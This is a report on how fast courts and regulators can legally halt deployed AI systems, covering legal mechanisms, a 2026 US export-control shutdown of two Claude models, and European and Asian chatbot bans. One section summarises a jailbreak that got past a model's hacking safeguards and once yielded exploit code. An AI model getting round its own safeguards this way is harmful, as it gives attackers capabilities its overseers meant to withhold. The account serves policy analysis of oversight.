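# How fast courts and regulators can legally halt a deployed AI system

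## What does it mean to halt an AI system, and how is the time measured?

To halt an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to stop its use by force of law after people have begun to rely on it. A halt may cover the whole system, a single function, or use in one country only. Governments have long experience of quickly stopping dangerous products, such as contaminated medicines and faulty cars, but deployed AI is a newer target for these powers. Some forms of it are much easier to switch off than others. The speed of a halt depends on the system's form, how much has to stop, who gives the order, and how long the harm continues before anyone with authority hears of it.

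### Where the model runs

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer, a process called inference. Halting the system means stopping inference or cutting users off from it, so it matters who holds the file.

Most people use AI through a hosted model. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider keeps control after release. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the provider can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down entirely. An order to halt a hosted model therefore needs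 to address only the provider. Because the provider can cut off public access while still running the model internally, the order has to specify whether it requires ending public access or shutting the model down entirely.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights as a file that anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free to everyone. The important distinction for a halt is whether the weights can be downloaded, as they can for Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. An authority can still order the developer to stop distributing such a model, or a particular business to stop using it, but it cannot recall every copy.

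The third form is software inside a product, such as a car or a medical device. A halt may mean taking the machine out of service, forbidding it to work in certain conditions, or replacing its software. This is easier when the company owns the machines, as Waymo does with its driverless taxis. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, that it owned all 3,871 vehicles affected by a software fault (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It had no other owners or dealers to notify and could install the repair itself. A manufacturer that has sold its machines to thousands of customers may first have to find those customers.

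One model can be deployed in several ways at once. DeepSeek offers its models both through its own app and as downloads, so a regulator could close the app in one country while downloaded copies kept running there.

### How much has to stop

A full shutdown is the bluntest of several measures. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the steps a developer can take after release into five groups. The paper is meant for companies, but an authority with a broad enough power could order the same steps.

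| Grade of intervention | Example | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block one account or a group of accounts | Service to everyone else |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | The same service, in smaller quantity |
| Restrict a capability | Filter out computer code that looks malicious | The model's other functions |
| Restrict a use | Forbid high-stakes applications | All other uses |
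| Shut down | Take the model off the market | The provider's other models |

These grades can be combined. In a scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers that political operatives are using its model to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of requests per hour for all customers except those it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill, which is not law, has similar graduated measures and also includes moving whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Some partial halts are specific to a product. Waymo, for example, first dealt with its fault by restricting its cars' use of freeways.

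The grade of halt affects how quickly an official can act. A sudden shutdown of a hosted model can break services that other companies have built on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could itself cause deaths. An official who can only switch everything off therefore has good reason to wait for stronger evidence than they would need to disable a single function.

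Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a "recall" includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, even if nothing physically returns to the provider. A "withdrawal" keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, so a withdrawal alone may leave existing users with a working system.

### Who gives the order

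A court acts at the request of a party such as an injured person, a competitor or a government agency. Ordinary lawsuits are too slow for emergencies, so US federal courts can make two kinds of provisional order. The quicker is the temporary restraining order (TRO), a short-term order that preserves the situation until a hearing. A judge may grant one immediately and without notice to the opposing party, according to *Temporary Restraining Order*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Lawyers call a decision ex parte when the judge has heard only the side requesting it.

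Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), sets strict conditions for an order without notice. The applicant must swear to specific facts that clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will follow before the other side can respond. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and the reasons the court should not require it.

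The second order is the preliminary injunction, which usually follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. A judge may issue one only after notice to the other side. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) lists what the judge weighs: whether the applicant is likely to win the case, whether it faces irreparable harm in the meantime, what harm the order would do to the defendant, and where the public interest lies. In Goldberg's main example, several states challenged President Trump's executive order on birthright citizenship, and a federal court granted a TRO two days after they asked and a preliminary injunction two weeks later. That case depended largely on a question of constitutional law. A dispute over whether a model is dangerous would also need technical evidence, so two days may be optimistic.

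A regulator acts under a statute that defines what it may order and what it must do first. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), for instance, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes the request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The dialogue may produce a better remedy than a recall would, but it takes time, and the model can stay in use in the meantime.

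An official may also have the power to order a stop first and face questions afterwards. Such a power is called a pre-authorised emergency power if a legislature enacted it before any crisis, and Lieu's bill would create one for AI. Officials can also use older powers, as in June 2026, when a letter led the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models for all customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the letter came from the US Commerce Department.

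A company that objects to an order from an agency or official can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency or official acted lawfully. Review does not necessarily pause the order, so the company may also need a stay, a ruling that suspends the order while the challenge goes on. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not stay the order, so the model would remain off in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A victim may seek a TRO or preliminary injunction against an AI provider, and a provider may seek one against the government.

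### Detection, decision and compliance

The time from the start of a harm to the end of the use that causes it has three parts:

**total time = detection time + decision time + compliance time**

Detection time runs from the start of the harm until an authority able to act learns of it. Decision time runs from then until the authority issues a binding order, and it includes any investigation, negotiation or hearing. Compliance time runs from the order until the system stops.

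Suppose that a company hosts a model which hospitals use to suggest drug doses. On 1 March it installs an update, after which the model recommends slightly too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys. A few patients bleed each week, but their doctors attribute it to the illness because such patients sometimes bleed anyway. On 14 June a pharmacist who has compared records from several hospitals reports the pattern to the regulator. The regulator issues an order on the 15th, and six hours later the company has disabled the dosing function. Detection takes 105 days, the decision one day and compliance a quarter of a day. The regulator acts within a day of the report, but patients have been at risk for three and a half months. If the decision and compliance had been instant, the episode would have been just over 1 per cent shorter.

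Detection time runs until an authority learns of the incident, even if the company already knows, so the design of reporting duties matters. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give a provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the government. An official could learn of the incident sooner another way. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, even the company finds out from investigative journalists. But if the report were the only source, those 15 days could easily exceed the decision and compliance times combined.

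The three parts are not equally easy to measure. A TRO issued without notice must state the date and hour it was issued, so the end of decision time is often known exactly. A harm rarely has a clear start date. Whether compliance time has an end point depends on how the system is deployed. For a hosted model, it ends when the provider closes access, and for a fleet of cars, when the last affected car is off the road or repaired. For an open-weight model, one can time the removal of the official download, but people may keep using existing copies.

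### How long the order lasts

An order issued quickly may not last long, so how long it lasts should be measured separately, from the day of issue until it lapses or someone lifts or overturns it. A TRO issued without notice expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause or the restrained party agrees to a longer extension. The restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve the order sooner, on two days' notice or less if the court allows. Goldberg mentions a union challenge to a US government resignation offer in which the court granted a TRO, then dissolved it days later because it found that it lacked jurisdiction. In another case, a judge granted and extended a TRO, then refused a preliminary injunction after full argument.

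A preliminary injunction can last for months or years, but the losing side can appeal it immediately, while most rulings cannot be appealed until the case ends. Orders from officials can also be brief. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on the two Claude models after 18 days, according to a company notice reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). A brief order is enough if the provider has fixed the fault by the time the order ends. Otherwise the system returns to use with the same fault, and the authority has to start again.

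### Stops that no authority ordered

Companies often withdraw AI systems on their own initiative. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta removed Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. These withdrawals are not halts in the legal sense and need to be counted separately, because how fast a provider acts by choice is little guide to how fast an authority can force an unwilling one to act. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither product had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will grow less willing to pull models as businesses come to depend on them more.

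Waymo's 2026 recall belongs in this separate count, although it went through an official procedure. On 18 May, seven of the company's cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. An internal committee restricted freeway driving the next day. The company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. The formal report to NHTSA is dated 2 July, three days after the repairs were complete, and its chronology lists no government order. The partial stop seems to have taken one day. However, Waymo cars had also driven into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, and the company had imposed an earlier restriction that lasted until it made operational changes. The May restriction came 38 days after the first Phoenix event.

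When an authority puts pressure on a company, a voluntary stop is harder to distinguish from a legal one. In December 2025 Waymo announced a voluntary software recall, two months after federal investigators began looking into its cars' illegal passing of school buses, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The investigation presumably hastened the recall. But authorities in Texas had also asked the company to suspend service in school districts, and Waymo, which considered its recent software fixes sufficient, declined.

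## How did the US government take two Claude models offline within hours?

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The department used an export-control law that Congress had written for transfers of goods and technology. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether the law allowed this use.

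### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models, which are two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and had received its approval to deploy it.

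By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. That day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, Herrera and Nolan report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

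Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government then called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The models were still up when the deadline passed, and the Commerce letter arrived almost three hours later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

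| Part of the total time | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Launch on 9 June to Jassy's call with Bessent on 11 June | About two days |
| Decision | That call to the letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June | About one day |
| Compliance | The letter to the loss of access at about 10 pm | Under five hours |

The compliance time is the most reliable of these figures. The detection time assumes that the danger began at launch, but nobody has shown that the jailbreak hurt anyone. It therefore measures how long the public could use a possibly unsafe model before officials heard of the flaw. The government also had help, because Amazon's staff found the problem and one of the few people who can easily reach a cabinet secretary reported it.

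The decision could have taken longer than the day between Jassy's call and the letter, since officials may already have been considering controls for weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

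### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans in the United States could in principle have kept using both models.

The words "wherever located" created the difficulty. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Blocking internet addresses outside the country would therefore not have been enough. For example, a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, but may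 use the same company account as a colleague with a green card, who is not.

The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Any breach risked criminal and civil penalties, so the safe course was to close both models to everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not mention. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

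A narrower order might have taken longer to carry out, because checking passports or immigration papers for a very large user base takes weeks at best. Shutting down the hosted models entirely took an evening. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that at least the official who signed the letter intended the order to be this broad.

### What the jailbreak could do

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The company also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In its 30 June account, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to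 exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested reproduced the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

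The administration considered the jailbreak far more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to take the matter seriously or to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026). Lutnick's letter instead cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

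Press reports said the government also acted because it suspected that a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

Anthropic has the better evidence on whether Fable gave an attacker anything new in this instance. It named the models it had tested and gave the results, while the government says it ran its own tests but has put none of them on the public record. But officials may not have been asking that question. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools and controlling it simply because it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses only the first concern.

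An administration official told Axios that no other company's model matched Mythos. Someone who believes this would find even a bypass used for a trivial task alarming, because only the safeguards keep the public from using the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic responded that the technique got through only the outermost layer. It had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the jailbreak let one of those through. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. Outsiders cannot determine from the public record whether the bypass could have been widened, and an official with one day to decide could hardly have done so either.

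### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually puts an item on a published list that any exporter can check.

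An "is informed" letter lets BIS bypass the list by privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement can start immediately. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to certain Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was broader than earlier ones because it covered every foreign national in the world.

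Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries. The regulation names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. It also allows BIS to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence.

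The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Act itself. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it permits interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The government held no public rulemaking first because the export law largely removes that requirement. Federal agencies must normally follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires them to publish most proposed rules and consider comments before the rules take effect. The export law's section on procedure, *Administrative procedure* (2024) in the U.S. Code, exempts actions taken under the law from this requirement, with two exceptions set out elsewhere.

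Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review either. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy examine companies' export licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter like this one needs no formal sign-off from them. Commerce could therefore act as soon as its Secretary was ready, although Axios reported that the Secretary was following the President's instructions.

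Section 4817 restricts Commerce more than Kessler's answer implies. According to its text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary may control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which describes an interagency identification process that must "include a notice and comment period". The APA exemption does not obviously remove a requirement that Congress wrote into the export law itself. Four House members from both parties raised this with Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking on what basis Commerce claimed the authority to skip the process, if it had done so.

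The statute presents interim controls as one way to control technology that the full process has already identified. The department might answer that they exist for technology too new to have gone through that process, which would be a sensible policy but doesn't match the statute. Section 744.22 requires no such identification, but it deals with military intelligence in particular countries, and Lutnick used it to cover a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or use.

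### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even a properly issued letter can restrict only exports, re-exports and transfers. Fable is a hosted model, so users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights. The order covers ordinary users only if this exchange counts as an export.

Three days after the shutdown, before the letter's text was public, law professor Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. His argument depends on what the government was controlling. The model weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect foreign staff at Anthropic who can handle the weights, not ordinary users.

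The model's answers are a harder case because the regulations define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might count as technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released them to that user. On this reading, the government could control certain dangerous outputs. To justify cutting off all access, it would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those outputs, so the legal question would again depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

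Rozenshtein is much more doubtful that access is an export in its own right. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which would make little sense if BIS already had that power. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 telling industry that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

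Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. Someone chatting with Fable sees none of its weights, source code or architecture.

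The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy of some of its abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to this argument, if enough answers can reproduce a model, selling answers amounts to releasing it. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, which is then translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly cannot read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of this laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation a release.

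The analogy is good but not conclusive. BIS chose to write the object code exclusion into its rules, and a court might not extend it to a technology the drafters never considered. Distillation would also be a stronger ground for restricting a customer who sends millions of automated queries than a student who sends ten, but Lutnick did not distinguish between them in his letter.

The essay also rejects the theory based on outputs, because the letter named the models but did not identify particular outputs or the controlled items they would be needed for. It suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for widely disseminated software. That defence fits awkwardly with the essay's main argument, because claiming that Anthropic had already disseminated Fable means treating access as a kind of distribution, which is close to what the government needed to prove.

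On these readings, the government's legal case was strongest where it had least to gain. It could probably bar foreign employees from accessing the weights, and it had an arguable case for restricting particular dangerous outputs. The worldwide ban on access, which took the models offline in one evening, had the weakest legal support.

### Would sanctions law have fitted better?

The President can also use another emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which underlies most of the US economic sanctions administered by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). IEEPA looks promising at first because it covers transactions and dealings in foreign-owned property as well as exports, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. Under IEEPA, officials would have had less need to prove that a conversation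 with a model releases anything.

The Harvard essay nevertheless argues that this basis is even weaker. The Berman Amendment forbids using IEEPA to control "informational materials", and a model that answers questions in prose is arguably a source of them. The most relevant existing emergency order, Executive Order 13873 on information and communications technology, covers imports from foreign adversaries, but Fable was an American service provided to both allies and adversaries. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which made the June shutdown so quick.

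Section 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds, forbids the Secretary to use its emerging-technology power over technology described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), where the Berman Amendment appears. That ground was therefore open to the same objection as IEEPA, which qualifies the essay's description of the Berman Amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack.

### The settlement and the lawsuit

Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. By Sunday 14 June it had senior technical staff in Washington, but on Tuesday the talks stalled with the controls still in place. Wide consultation began only after the letter, under pressure. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, a US official told Axios, and agency heads approved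 the fixes only gradually.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Only a short list of vetted organisations could use it, which made it much easier to tell who might be using it.

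Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* treats this as proof that a narrower remedy was available from the start. That seems right for Mythos 5. For Fable, which had a vast public user base, the remedy was technical. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Two and a half weeks may be a reasonable time for such a repair, but the government could have set a deadline for it and let the model stay online.

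Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer in a lawsuit against the order, points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

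That customer was Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and lost access with everyone else. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that it wanted the order struck down and also planned to request an injunction. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under both the export law and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. In the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" against it, presumably to show that the government had caused the loss.

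*Legion Legaltech v. United States* would have faced a major obstacle, because the section that exempts export controls from rulemaking requirements also exempts them from the APA's chapter on judicial review. That chapter ordinarily lets an injured party ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, or to postpone its effect while the case proceeds. Without it, Legion could not have won merely by showing that the evidence about the jailbreak was weak.

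The exclusion still leaves room for some court challenges. It does not mention constitutional claims, and US judges have generally been willing to consider whether an official exceeded the powers Congress granted, even where ordinary review is unavailable. Legion made the second kind of claim when it argued that access is not an export. Such claims are hard to win because the challenger must show that the official lacked the power altogether, not just that the official used it badly. The dispute over the word "release" therefore mattered a great deal to Legion.

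No judge ruled on the dispute, because Legion dropped its suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Legion had sued 11 days after the first letter, and Commerce withdrew the controls seven days later. The shutdown took under five hours, but that figure comes from a single hosted provider that obeyed at once and then negotiated. A company that kept its model running while it sought a court order would have risked criminal penalties on an untested point of law, and nobody yet knows how long it could have held out. Kessler regards such controls as available for further use. He told the House committee that companies now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they stay outside the government's voluntary testing arrangements.

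## How quickly have other governments stopped AI services already in use?

Other governments have stopped or restricted AI services already in use, each only in its own country. More than three years before the Fable 5 shutdown, Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline nationwide under a law that wasn't written for chatbots. Italy has since banned DeepSeek's chatbot too. South Korea persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, over sexualised images of real people.

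| Service and country | Starting event | Date of stop | Days between | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | 28 April 2023 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Regulator's first questions, 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 2 | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Regulator's first questions, 31 January 2025 | 15 February 2025, by agreement | 15 | 28 April 2025 |
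| Grok, Indonesia | Surge of sexualised images from about 29 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 12 | From 1 February 2026, with conditions |
| Grok, Malaysia | The same surge | 11 January 2026 | 13 | 23 January 2026 |

The intervals are only roughly comparable because they start from different events. The two DeepSeek counts start when a regulator was already asking questions, so they leave out the time it took to detect the problem, while the Grok counts start with the harm itself.

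### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The service had a data breach on 20 March 2023, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted after press reports about it, according to a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban such processing. A hosted chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so in practice the order banned the service in Italy.

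The Garante's president signed the order alone, which its internal rules allow in urgent cases, and the other commissioners ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). If he had waited for them to meet, the order would have come 19 days after the breach instead of ten.

The ten-day figure makes the Garante look faster than it was. The breach drew its attention, but most of its objections concerned other faults, including inaccurate statements about real people and the lack of any age filter on a service meant for users over 13, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Those faults had existed since the service opened to the public, 120 days before the president signed the order.

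The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. By 1 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company would immediately stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder (2023), so compliance took two days at most.

Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT despite the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered, while searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user's traffic appear to come from another country.

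The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, such as publishing a notice explaining how it trained its models and giving people a way to object to the use of their data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands*, 2023), 29 days after the order. One condition was an age gate that relied on whatever age the user typed in. OpenAI could return this quickly partly because the Garante allowed more time for proper age verification, the hardest fix. The plan for it was due at the end of May, and OpenAI could begin carrying it out as late as 30 September.

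### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the app was gone but registered users could still log in through the website. On 30 January it banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy.

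Garante Privacy could decide in only two days because it did not have to test DeepSeek's model or prove that the model had hurt anyone. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists violations that an official could establish without an on-site inspection. The privacy policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and stated that DeepSeek kept the data in China. The companies had also not named a representative in the EU.

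The Garante called the ban "definitive", so it has no expiry date, even though the investigation was still open. The companies had 60 days to challenge the ban in court. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, found that it was still in force after a year. The ban does not cover downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, because people who run them on their own computers send the companies no data.

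About a dozen other European authorities looked into DeepSeek, and their inquiries moved far more slowly. In Germany, the Berlin data protection commissioner asked the company on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its app from German stores or make its data handling comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June she notified Apple and Google under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, that the app was illegal content. The notices were not binding, and both companies left the app in place. The Berlin commissioner and the Garante were both applying the GDPR to the same chatbot, but only the Garante issued a binding ban.

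South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also acted without a formal order. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025, found that the service was passing user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and recommended a suspension. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 pm on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The suspension was voluntary, although the commission's powers backed the recommendation.

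It also stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone else could open DeepSeek in a web browser. A commission official said that blocking the service would not be easy, and his colleague advised users not to type in personal information. The regulator was alarmed that DeepSeek was sending the text of users' prompts to a ByteDance subsidiary. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek blocked new transfers only on 10 April, 54 days after the downloads stopped, so the practice continued for existing users until then.

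The commission published its findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the recommendations would have the force of a correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, and that the company would then have 60 days to report on what it had done. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day halt. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations as partial, and an official admitted that the commission had not yet verified whether the transferred prompts had been deleted.

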